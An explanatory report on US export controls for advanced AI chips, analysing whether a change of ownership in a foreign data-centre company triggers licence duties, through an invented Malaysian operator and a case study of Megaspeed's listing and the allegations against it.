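# Export controls on AI chips and changes in who owns the companies that hold them

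## What is an export control attached to, and what can change behind a company's name?

An export control is a rule that requires government permission, usually a licence, before anyone sends a sensitive item to a particular country or buyer, or for a particular use. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain these rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has expanded its controls on advanced computing since October 2022 to limit what companies headquartered in China can obtain for developing leading AI models.

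Most of these rules identify a buyer as a company, so someone BIS would have refused as a customer can take control of a company that holds thousands of controlled chips while its name, registration number and address stay the same. Ownership-driven leakage occurs when a restricted party gains access to controlled chips by owning or controlling the company that holds them.

### The four objects of a control

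An exporter finds out whether a shipment needs a licence by answering questions about it. The main ones in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the part of the regulations that sets out the procedure, concern the item, its destination, the end user who will receive it and the end use to which they will put it. (A further question covers conduct around a deal, such as financing a weapons project.)

For most goods, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item and its destination. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. Each entry gives a reason for control. The exporter looks up that reason in a table of countries, and an X in the destination's cell means that the shipment needs a licence, regardless of the buyer.

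Controls on end users depend on who the buyer is. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that can receive controlled goods only with a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Controls on end use cover purposes such as nuclear weapons, missiles or military intelligence, whoever the buyer is.

These controls also differ in what the exporter has to know. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), another law firm's guide, the item-based controls and the Entity List apply even to an exporter who had no knowledge of the violation. Many end-use controls apply only where the exporter had "knowledge", which includes reason to know and awareness of a high probability. An exporter may not know that a company has a hidden owner.

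An "end user" in this system is normally a legal entity, meaning a company or other body that the law treats as one person, whoever owns it. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), a listing covers a company's branches, because they are part of the company, but does not in itself cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, parent or sister company. An unlisted affiliate that acts as a front for the listed company probably breaks other provisions, but because of what it does, not merely because of who owns it. BIS wrote an Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to extend list restrictions to companies that listed parties own 50 percent or more, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

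One control on AI chips, the headquarters test, does depend on who owns the buyer. A buyer anywhere in the world needs a licence if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the test to November 2023.

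An exporter answers all these questions at the time of a transaction. Afterwards, the item stays the same and the destination changes only if somebody moves the chips, but the end user and the end use can change while the chips sit in the same rack. Under the EAR, a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. A sale of shares fits that definition awkwardly, because the company named on the paperwork stays the same.

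### Why the years after a sale matter

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS explains that it controls the chips because large amounts of computing power can train and run AI models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order.) A chip can do this work for years, and large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years. The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers long after the chips arrived, which would make little sense if installed chips soon lost their value. A check at the time of sale therefore has to hold good for a long time, during which a company can easily change hands more than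 once.

### Owning, controlling and using

Meranti Compute Sdn. Bhd. is an invented private company that runs a data centre in Malaysia. Its only shareholder is Meranti Holdings, a Singapore holding company owned by a Singaporean family. In 2024 Meranti Compute buys 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models. The purchase is lawful and needs no licence, because Malaysia did not join the destinations that require one for such chips until November 2026, neither Meranti Compute nor its parent is headquartered in China, and nobody involved is on a restricted-party list. The family later sells Meranti Holdings to a buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

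Meranti Compute owns the chips both before and after that sale because the law treats a company as a person distinct from its shareholders, a doctrine called legal personality. English judges settled this in *Salomon* in 1897. Shanmugam and Hooi (2021) note in *Group Companies* that Malaysia has since put the principle into statute, and that it separates a parent from its subsidiary just as it separates a company from its individual shareholders. The statute is the Companies Act 2016, which Malaysia's domestic trade ministry, KPDN, publishes as *Laws of Malaysia Act 777*. Under section 20, a company exists until the registrar removes it from the register, and under section 21 it can own property itself. Under section 28, changing a company's name does not change its rights and obligations.

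The family owned shares in a company that owned shares in a company that owned chips, so it never owned the chips themselves. Its shares gave it control, meaning the power to choose the directors and through them to decide what the data centre does. Meranti's customers use the chips to run their programs, but they don't own them or have any say in how the company operates. In a small firm one person may own, control and use everything, but in a data-centre business the owner, controller and user are usually different parties. An export control that names the legal owner can therefore miss a change in who controls or uses the chips.

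Two terms describe who owns or controls a company, and they can refer to different parties. One of them, the ultimate parent, is always a company. Malaysian law has a close equivalent, the "ultimate holding company", found by working upwards from subsidiary to parent. A company is a subsidiary if another company controls the make-up of its board, controls more than half of its votes, or holds more than half of its shares (excluding preference shares).

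A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, behind any intermediate companies or nominees. In Malaysia that must be a human being, according to the *Beneficial Ownership Reporting Framework of Companies* from SSM, the companies registrar. The usual threshold is 20 percent of the shares or votes, but someone with less still counts if they control the company by other means. Suppose the family had sold to a Singapore company owned by one investor living in Shanghai. The ultimate parent would be Singaporean, but the beneficial owner would be a resident of China.

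### How control changes while the company stays the same

A change of control is any event that gives a different party the power to direct a company, whether or not anyone sells shares. The table applies the main kinds to Meranti Compute. The last column covers the company's register of members, which lists its direct shareholders and is a natural first place to check for a change.

| Event | What happens | Meranti Compute's register of members |
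|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | Meranti Holdings sells its shares in Meranti Compute | New name |
| Sale higher up | The family sells Meranti Holdings | No change |
| Issue of new shares | Meranti Compute issues enough shares to an investor to outvote Meranti Holdings | New name beside the old one |
| Spin-off | Meranti Holdings passes its shares in Meranti Compute to the family or to a new group | New names |
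| Nominee shareholding | Someone holds the shares on paper and takes instructions from another person | The nominee's name only |
| Takeover by creditors | After a default, a receiver or liquidator takes charge | No change at first |
| Control by contract or financing | A management agreement or loan terms give an outsider the final say | No change |

All of these have ordinary commercial uses, such as when a founder retires, a start-up raises money or a lender protects a loan. A change of control alone is therefore weak evidence of evasion, and an agency that treated every one as suspect would spend most of its time on harmless deals.

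The sale higher up the ownership chain is the simplest way for the invented operator to come under new control. The parties sign in Singapore, nothing happens in Malaysia, and Meranti Compute still has one shareholder with the same name. With a few more holding companies in other countries, the sale could take place several levels of ownership above the company that holds the chips.

Nominees cause a different difficulty, because a nominee can start taking instructions from a new person without any shares being transferred. In Malaysia, section 4 of the Act counts shares that a nominee holds for a parent company as the parent's own, but somebody has to know about the arrangement before the law can be applied to it.

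A lender could have a decisive hold over Meranti Compute without being its parent in Malaysian law, because Section 4 disregards any power that a person holds under the terms of a company's debentures (its formal loan instruments) and generally disregards shares that a lender holds only as security. If the company goes into liquidation, the beneficial-ownership reporting rules no longer apply to it, according to SSM's guidance, just as the directors lose charge of the business. Malaysian definitions do not bind BIS, but a chip seller trying to find out who runs Meranti Compute would be working largely from records based on them.

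Control by contract can be the hardest kind to detect. A customer might finance the whole data centre in return for a veto over its other customers, or a management company might run it under a long agreement. Malaysian law covers some forms of control that don't depend on shareholding. The Act treats anyone whose instructions most of the directors habitually follow as a director, except professional advisers, and the definition of a beneficial owner that Skrine's *The Companies Amendment Act 2024* quotes includes a person with "ultimate effective control". To apply these definitions to a particular company, a seller would need to read its contracts and know how its board behaves. An outside seller can rarely do either, and it cannot look up the answer because SSM opens the ownership records only to authorities, the beneficial owners and people those owners authorise.

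An asset sale is much easier to see than a sale of the company. If Meranti Compute sold its 8,000 chips to another Malaysian company, there would be an invoice and a new legal owner. If the new owner ran the chips, it would plainly be a new end user, even if nobody unplugged a server. Since November 2026 the licence requirement for advanced chips has covered transfers within Malaysia as well as shipments to it. But acquiring the company gives the buyer much the same result, and may well be more convenient because the building, the power contract and the staff come with it.

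### Smuggling and remote rental

Reports of restricted parties getting hold of AI chips often concern smuggling, in which someone sends the chips to a forbidden destination or recipient without the necessary licence, perhaps through a front company or with false papers. An end-use check, a visit or inquiry by officials to confirm where an item is and who has it, can detect smuggling because the chips are no longer where the buyer declared them to be. At Meranti Compute after the sale, the same officials would find 8,000 chips in the right building, in the possession of the right company. To learn more, they would have to ask who controls the company, and the people answering would work for the new owner.

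A customer in another country can rent computing time and send its work over the internet without any transfer of chips or shares. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power in this way was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows that position considerably. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre, or to keep them there after a change of use, when the supplier or operator knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

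"Large" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so it takes fewer than 800 to exceed that threshold, and Meranti Compute has ten times that number.

A customer that rents computing capacity is in a weaker position than an owner. Meranti Compute can refuse to renew a customer's contract, cut off its access, or tell BIS who it is, but a new owner can replace the managers who would make those decisions. Rental starts to look like control by contract when one customer takes all the capacity for years and has also paid for the building.

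## What does the law require when a company holding controlled chips is sold?

The EAR regulate what people do with goods and have no general rule about selling a foreign company that owns them. Whether the sale of Meranti Compute needs a licence depends on whether it counts as an export (a shipment out of the United States), a reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or an in-country transfer. Nothing crosses a border when a family in Singapore sells its shares, so the sale could only be an in-country transfer. BIS does not seem to have published guidance on whether it is one. Based on the wording of the regulations, a sale of shares probably isn't a transfer, in which case a buyer can take control of 8,000 installed chips without US approval.

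### The time of the transaction

BIS's *§ 736.2 General prohibitions and determination of applicability* sets out the EAR's main duties as ten general prohibitions. Most apply to a person who exports, reexports or transfers an item. General Prohibition Five, for instance, forbids "knowingly" doing so where part 744 bars the end user or end use. The nuclear control in BIS's *Title 15* rules depends on what the sender knows "at the time of the export or reexport".

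An exporter gains no legal protection by avoiding the facts. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an item is bound for the wrong user, use or destination. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a red flag creates a duty to inquire. They add that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a reseller resells the chips, unless those companies had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them.

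A delivery does not become unlawful because of something the supplier learns later. Suppose Meranti Compute's supplier reads in December 2026 that a Chinese company has bought Meranti Holdings. The supplier did nothing wrong by delivering chips in 2024 and has no duty to get them back. But if it still has 1,000 chips to deliver on an old order, it must judge that shipment by the facts on the day the chips leave, including the new owner.

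According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the guidance that BIS issued in May 2026 treats the headquarters test as strict liability, so it applies whatever the sender knows. A supplier that did not know about the Chinese parent could still be liable for those 1,000 chips. Strict liability still requires an export, reexport or transfer, however, and it is not clear that the 8,000 chips already in the racks have undergone one.

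### Is a sale of shares an in-country transfer?

BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user of an item" within one foreign country. The definition doesn't mention shares, owners or control.

A typical case involves goods that pass from one company to another. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update EAR99 In-Country Transfers Lead to Penalty* describes how Exyte China supplied 884 items, such as flowmeters and pressure transmitters, for a factory of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. The goods were worth about $2.85 million, and local Chinese suppliers handled the transactions. BIS accepted that Exyte China had not understood that it needed a licence, but the company knew who the end user was. The penalty was $1.5 million.

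A takeover arguably counts too. BIS added the words "end use" to the definition in 2016, and four commenters objected that exporters could neither know about nor control changes of use. BIS replied in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that officials approve a licence for the use described to them and might have refused a different use, so a change of use is material. The same reasoning fits a change of owner. Officials who approved a sale to a Singaporean family's company might well have refused one to a Chinese family's. The headquarters test also depends on the ultimate parent, so the parent's location is part of what makes an end user acceptable.

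That argument is harder to reconcile with the text. If the end user is the legal entity that runs the chips, Meranti Compute is the end user both before and after the sale. The treatment of corporate groups also suggests this. *Intra-Company Transfer* (2009), from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, notes that a company with several subsidiaries in one foreign country must seek authorisation to move controlled items between them. If subsidiaries with the same owner are still separate end users, it would be odd for one to become a different end user because its owner changed.

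It's also hard to say who would be making the transfer. The family sells its shares, and Meranti Compute keeps the chips. A BIS guidance page still describes an in-country transfer as a shipment, transmission or release "from one person to another person", which a share sale is not. That page carries less weight than the regulation and is inconsistent with it, because the regulation also covers a change in end use, which a company can make without giving the item to anybody.

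The broad reading would also have very wide effects. If a share sale counted as a transfer, the new licence requirement for transfers within Malaysia would apply, and the family would need American permission to sell Meranti Holdings to a Japanese pension fund. BIS may want such a power, but it would probably have written that into the rules.

So the narrow reading is the better one, but a cautious buyer would not treat the point as settled. It could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, though a buyer with something to hide has good reason not to. Under *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers licence processing, BIS answers these requests within 30 calendar days.

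### What a licence adds

Meranti Compute bought its chips in 2024 without needing a licence, so it has no licence conditions to obey. An operator that buys chips in Malaysia today usually does have such conditions. Suppose Meranti Compute orders 2,000 more chips in 2027, and its American supplier obtains a licence to send them.

Under Part 750, that licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application. As the licensee, the supplier is responsible for the proper use of the licence and for all its conditions except those directed at somebody else. It must tell Meranti Compute in writing which conditions apply to Meranti. General Prohibition Nine prohibits anyone from breaching those conditions.

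Since 2016, the standard first condition on BIS licences has barred the buyer from reexporting the items or transferring them within the country unless a licence or exception covers the move or no licence is needed. A takeover breaches this condition only if it is a transfer, so the same difficulty arises. BIS could instead add a condition about ownership to a particular licence.

Part 750 addresses ownership only in its rules on changing a name. If a company on a licence changes its name, BIS may approve the new name on the existing licence, provided that the company has not changed owners since BIS issued it. The request must include a statement on whether ownership has changed. The regulation classes a change in ownership, including a merger or acquisition, as a material change, and says the licensee "should" submit a new application. This is the closest the EAR come to treating a new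 owner as a new customer. In practice, the procedure works best when the company changes its name, and a buyer who wants to avoid attention will keep the old one. The text also doesn't specify what share of a company must change hands, or whether the sale of a parent company, such as Meranti Holdings, counts as a change in the ownership of Meranti Compute.

BIS's rules also treat a licence applicant's answers as "continuing representations", and the applicant must promptly report any material change in the facts relating to the transaction, even after BIS has granted the licence. A takeover of Meranti Compute while the 2,000 chips are still in a warehouse in California would surely be a material change. A takeover three years after delivery may not count, since the transaction is over by then. The duty falls on the applicant, here the supplier, which may not know that its former customer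 has a new owner.

Hiding a material fact to obtain a licence has harsher consequences, because the licence is then void from the day BIS issued it. If the family had already agreed to sell to a Chinese company and the application left this out, the supplier would have shipped all 2,000 chips without a valid licence.

BIS can also revoke a licence without notice. Revocation prevents further shipments, and BIS can order the return of goods still in transit, but Part 750 has no procedure for recalling chips that have arrived. A licence normally lasts four years, which is less than the working life of many servers. Its expiry ends the permission to ship. Part 750 lists events that release a buyer from the licence's conditions, such as the item no longer needing a licence, but expiry is not one of them.

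The procedure for transferring a licence, in section 750.10, is mostly irrelevant to a takeover because it concerns the right to ship goods out of the United States. The licensee needs BIS's written approval before passing that right to another party, which must be subject to American jurisdiction, have a principal interest in the transaction and accept responsibility for the shipment. BIS approves only one such transfer per licence. In its *Website Notice on Transfers of Licenses* (2009), BIS warned merging companies that the licensee must make the request before it ceases to exist. The rule therefore matters if somebody buys the American supplier and dissolves it, but not if somebody buys a Malaysian data centre, which has no export licence to transfer.

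### Dealing in chips after a violation

General Prohibition Ten can apply to chips that never move. It bars anyone from, among other things, buying, selling, using, storing, financing or servicing an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. No licence exception is available. BIS's list of violations extends the ban to negotiating such deals. BIS's *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* confirms, in a passage on goods sent to Libya, that the ban also binds foreigners, so a maintenance firm in Johor or a bank in Singapore could break it without dealing with an American.

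After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS applied the prohibition to goods already abroad by publishing a list of aircraft that it linked to violations of its new controls. According to International Trade Insights' *BIS Signals Aggressive Enforcement Approach to Russia-Related EAR Violations* (2022), Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the aim was "to put the world on notice". A company that serviced a listed aircraft could hardly claim it didn't know about the suspected violation. BIS could name a data centre in the same way.

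However, the prohibition applies only if a violation has occurred, is occurring or is planned. If Meranti Compute bought its chips lawfully and the sale of its parent was not a transfer, there is no violation, and engineers and banks can go on working for the new owner. If the sale was an unlicensed transfer, anyone who knows about the violation is forbidden to do almost anything with the chips afterward. A great deal of money therefore depends on what the definition of "transfer" covers, which is unsettled.

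BIS has also held back from using the rule against data centres. Its May 2026 guidance allowed bona fide operators to keep using and servicing chips "until further notice", even if they may have received some without a required licence. Hogan Lovells interpret this to mean that doing so would not trigger General Prohibition Ten. The assurance covers only operators who otherwise comply with the EAR, and BIS can withdraw it.

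General Prohibition Seven can also stop servicing, even without an earlier violation. It bars "US persons" from providing services that they know will support a military-intelligence end user in China, even if the goods are outside the EAR. An American engineer would have to stop work at Meranti Compute if its new owner were such an end user.

### When the owner is on the Entity List

Under the "legally distinct" standard, a company's listing does not apply to its separate subsidiaries. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025) confirms that this standard returned when BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule.

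An Entity List restriction applies when a listed company is a party to the transaction. BIS's examples of parties are purchasers, intermediate consignees, ultimate consignees and end users, and do not include shareholders. Under the Entity List rules, a supplier can still sell to a customer it knows is owned by a listed company, provided the customer is not a front. BIS advises the supplier to check that the customer is a separate company and that the goods won't end up with the listed owner.

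### Five ways Meranti Compute could change hands

The table shows how these rules apply to the 8,000 installed chips if each event takes place in December 2026 and the narrow reading of "transfer" is right.

| Event | Licence for the installed chips? | Who must act? | Must anyone tell BIS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese investor buys 20 percent of Meranti Holdings | No | Nobody | No |
| A Chinese company buys all of Meranti Holdings | Not for the purchase, but a new use may need one | Meranti Compute, before the use changes | Only by applying for that licence |
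| A company on the Entity List buys all of Meranti Holdings | Not while Meranti Compute remains separate and keeps the chips | Meranti Compute, before its owner receives them | Only by applying for that licence |
| Meranti Compute sells the chips to another Malaysian company | Yes, unless the buyer's group is based in the United States | Meranti Compute | Yes, by an application or, for an American buyer, a report |
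| A lender enforces its security | Not if it takes the shares, but probably if it takes the chips | The lender and Meranti Compute | Only by applying for that licence |

New AI chips need a licence in every row, because exporting them to Malaysia now requires one for all but American-based groups. A new H100 that replaces a broken one also counts as a new export, even though the total in the data centre stays at 8,000. Ordinary parts such as fans and power cables generally need no licence for Malaysia unless a restricted party or a prohibited use is involved. Repair work is not itself an export, but an engineer who brings in a controlled part or sends controlled software is exporting it.

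**A minority purchase.** The investor's 20 percent stake leaves the family in charge and the ultimate parent in Singapore, so neither the headquarters test nor the Entity List applies. The purchase matters mainly for the next order of chips, because the rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China. If the investor were itself on the Entity List, a large minority stake or shared directors would be a red flag, according to BIS answers summarised in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. However, BIS wrote those answers for the Affiliates Rule, which it has since suspended. A veto over the choice of customers could give the investor real control with the same 20 percent, but the installed chips would still need no licence.

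The two readings of "transfer" differ most in their consequences when a Chinese company takes over the company holding the chips. If a Shenzhen company buys Meranti Compute, then on the narrow reading Meranti has the same right to run its chips as before. It can keep its engineers and its bank loans, and nobody has to inform BIS. On the broad reading, the chips underwent an unlicensed transfer when the deal closed, and General Prohibition Ten applies to everyone who knows about it.

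A change in how the chips are used after the sale is easier to classify. If Meranti Compute stops serving Malaysian firms and gives its computing power to its parent, that change of end use is an in-country transfer, regardless of who owns the shares. Morrison Foerster point out that the November 2026 rule covers such a switch, above its threshold for large amounts of computing power, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Meranti Compute would need a licence before making the switch. BIS could in principle enforce the rule against a Malaysian company, but it would first have to find out what the chips were running. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign firms by itself, while criminal cases go through the Justice Department and may need extradition.

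**A takeover by a listed company.** This differs little from the previous event, because Meranti Compute remains a separate company and its owner's listing does not extend to it. If the owner is based in Turkey, for example, the headquarters test doesn't apply either, so a listed owner could face fewer obstacles than an unlisted buyer from Shenzhen. But if the owner merges Meranti Compute into itself or turns it into a branch, the listed company becomes the end user, and the chips need a licence that BIS will usually refuse. For most listed companies the restriction covers everything subject to the EAR, so the fans and cables would need a licence too. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, Meranti Compute will come under its owner's restrictions for later transactions even without a merger.

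An **asset sale**, in which Meranti Compute sells the chips to another Malaysian operator, is the clearest of the five cases because the end user changes. Before November 2026, Meranti Compute would have needed a licence only for certain buyers, such as a listed company or one with a Chinese parent. Now it needs one for nearly any buyer in Malaysia, and BIS learns the buyer's name from the application. A sale and leaseback is less clear, because the definition of a transfer depends on the end user. If a finance company buys the chips and rents them straight back to Meranti Compute, the legal owner changes but the end user arguably doesn't.

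The buyer also needs to check the chips' history. If it learns that someone diverted some of them in violation of the EAR before they reached Meranti Compute, General Prohibition Ten bars it from buying or using those chips, even if Meranti Compute did nothing wrong.

**Seizure by a lender.** None of the ten general prohibitions makes an exception for creditors, so the result depends on what the lender takes. If Meranti Holdings pledged its shares in Meranti Compute, a bank that enforces the pledge becomes the new parent, and the same rules apply as in any other takeover. If the bank were Chinese, the headquarters test would apply to the next delivery of chips but not to those already installed.

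A lender with security over the chips themselves can remove them. Whether a bank that only stores 8,000 chips in a warehouse is their "end user" is debatable, but a prudent bank would seek a licence first. If the bank sells them to another operator in Malaysia, that operator is a new end user and the bank makes the transfer. If it sells them outside Malaysia, the sale involves a reexport, and the rules for the new destination apply. A bank that knows of an earlier violation is in a worse position, because General Prohibition Ten covers selling, storing and disposing of the chips, and its collateral may be worth very little.

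BIS cannot count on learning of the event from routine records in any of these cases. Avellar and Grunewald note that the EAR's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require a company to keep an inventory of its chips. Data centres that BIS has approved under its Validated End User programme must keep one and report twice a year, but Meranti Compute bought its chips as an ordinary customer, so these requirements do not apply to it.

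## What happened at Megaspeed?

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, mostly from data centres in Malaysia. Its ownership changed twice in 2023, and it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg. BIS put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, and two weeks later American prosecutors accused a Chinese businessman of diverting servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. They have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful, and no court has decided whether any of its chips went to China.

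In the invented sale of Meranti Compute, Meranti already had its chips when a Chinese company bought its parent. Megaspeed instead started with a Chinese parent, passed to a Singaporean owner, and seems to have bought nearly all its chips after that. The dispute over its ownership is therefore about whether the Singaporean owner really took control or did so only on paper.

### Two changes of owner in 2023

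Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese games company 7Road. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, uses corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past investment by the Chinese state. However, 7Road is a former parent, and its former investors are weak evidence about who runs Megaspeed now. 7Road also had no majority owner in 2024. Its largest shareholder, the executive Shuqi Meng, held 19 percent, and the top four together held about 54 percent, according to the investor-data site Simply Wall St.

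Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, dates the first change of owner to March 2023, when the company took the name Megaspeed and passed to a company called Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is also the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. (She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.)

In November 2023 a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, acquired all of Megaspeed, and Alice Huang stopped being a director. Singapore's company registrar lists Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the only director of both companies. Tan now signs statements as Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site retelling Bloomberg's investigation, the buyer was a shell company (one with no real business of its own) owned by Tan.

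Four days after that sale, according to Bloomberg, Nvidia made Megaspeed an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status for companies that rent out Nvidia chips. If the date is right, Nvidia had probably been assessing Megaspeed while Huang Le Limited still owned it, because four days is very little time to vet an unknown customer. Nvidia may also have known that the sale was coming.

### The chips and the money

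Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, through its affiliates, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The reported quantity is about 136,000 units, or roughly $34,000 each. That price fits individual AI processors better than whole servers, since a server with eight processors costs several hundred thousand dollars.

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online. Its later imports were worth about 800 times that. Loans and advance payments from customers, both common in the AI chip rental business, could explain the difference, but either could also have given an outsider some control over the company.

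Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, may have been one source of Megaspeed's money. Liang reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Whether this gave Alibaba any control depends on the terms, such as any right to veto Speedmatrix's other customers.

Crypto News Navigator, a minor site that also retells Bloomberg's findings, reports that Megaspeed leased computing power to Alibaba too. Nvidia maintained that Megaspeed's services were permitted cloud activity, a reasonable reading of the rules before BIS restricted large rentals to Chinese groups in November 2026. Chips that Alibaba rented in Malaysia would not have been smuggled, even if Alibaba had also helped pay for them.

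Ownership also mattered on the seller's side. Megaspeed reportedly bought some of its hardware from Aivres, the California subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. According to an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), Inspur then rebranded its American subsidiary as Aivres, which continued to buy Nvidia chips and export them through Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported Megaspeed's purchases from Aivres, as retold in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The $2 billion in that title is an earlier estimate of Megaspeed's spending on Nvidia processors and shouldn't be added to Bloomberg's figure.

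Inspur's listing did not cover its subsidiary Aivres, which is a separate company. An American supplier could deliver controlled chips to Aivres in California without exporting them. When Aivres then shipped servers containing the chips to Megaspeed, Inspur could profit as its parent company without being a party to the sale.

Purchases through intermediaries also make it harder for Nvidia to know where its chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* notes that Nvidia sells most data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and other partners. Nvidia may therefore have to combine several companies' records to learn how many chips one customer has received.

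### Inspections and the reported shortfall

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the two departments describe as its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

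Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. In a public letter in October 2025, the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership". The department had already been investigating for at least nine months.

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed's imports seemed too large for the data centres it had disclosed. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing power smugglers have taken to China, takes the reporting to insinuate that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported.

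A gap of that size is a good reason to investigate, but smuggling isn't the only possible explanation. Megaspeed has a Thai subsidiary, so some chips could be in Thailand. Others might be in storage until a data centre has enough power for them, or Megaspeed may have sold them lawfully. Import records can also count the same server twice if it crosses a border, goes back for repair and returns. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to match the serial numbers on the import papers to the chips in racks and warehouses.

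A site's electricity supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it could run. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) describes a February 2026 letter in which BDC, a large Asian data-centre operator, told its lenders that another tenant had taken all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed. Servers with Nvidia's recent chips draw roughly 1.3 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so that much power could run about 40,000 to 53,000 chips, or fewer if it also had to supply the cooling. Running all 136,000 would take about 175 to 230 megawatts. This doesn't prove that chips are missing, because Megaspeed could have used other sites, but an inspector could use the same comparison to judge whether a company's list of sites is plausible. The change of tenant also raises the question of where any chips installed at BDC went.

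Megaspeed replied to Bloomberg on 23 December 2025 in a statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected or reviewed it over six months. It claimed that these investigations had "confirmed" there was no evidence of illicit transfers, and it threatened legal action against Bloomberg.

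The American account supports only part of this. BIS did check Megaspeed, but the two departments have not announced that the check cleared the company, and the Justice Department took charge of a criminal investigation afterward. The open investigation makes it hard to believe that the government considered the matter closed, though it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law.

Nvidia made several spot checks at Megaspeed's sites in 2025 and said it had found no evidence of diversion. In November 2026 it was still describing the allegations as "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Yet it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records. It may have done so as a precaution, without having found any chips missing. Spot checks can't rule out diversion unless the inspectors account for every chip the company received.

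### The listing and the criminal charges

BIS's Entity List notice of 23 November 2026 covers seven companies: Megaspeed; its parent, Swiftdata; its Malaysian subsidiaries, MSFusion, Speedmatrix and Megaspeed International (which has the same name as the Singapore company); its Thai subsidiary, Megaspeed (Thailand); and Apex. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) points to Apex's business ties with Megaspeed.

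BIS said the US government had determined that the companies' activities went against American security or foreign policy interests. This is a standard ground for listing, and it doesn't show whether the main concern was missing chips, hidden owners or Chinese customers. Listing is an administrative decision, which BIS can make without proving a crime in court.

The listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has, but it may make the servers harder to keep running because many spare parts now need a licence too.

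Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS had to name each subsidiary it wanted to cover. It did not list Tan, Alice Huang or Huang Le Limited. A new company set up by one of them would not be on the list either, although a supplier who knew of the connection would have good reason to suspect it was a front.

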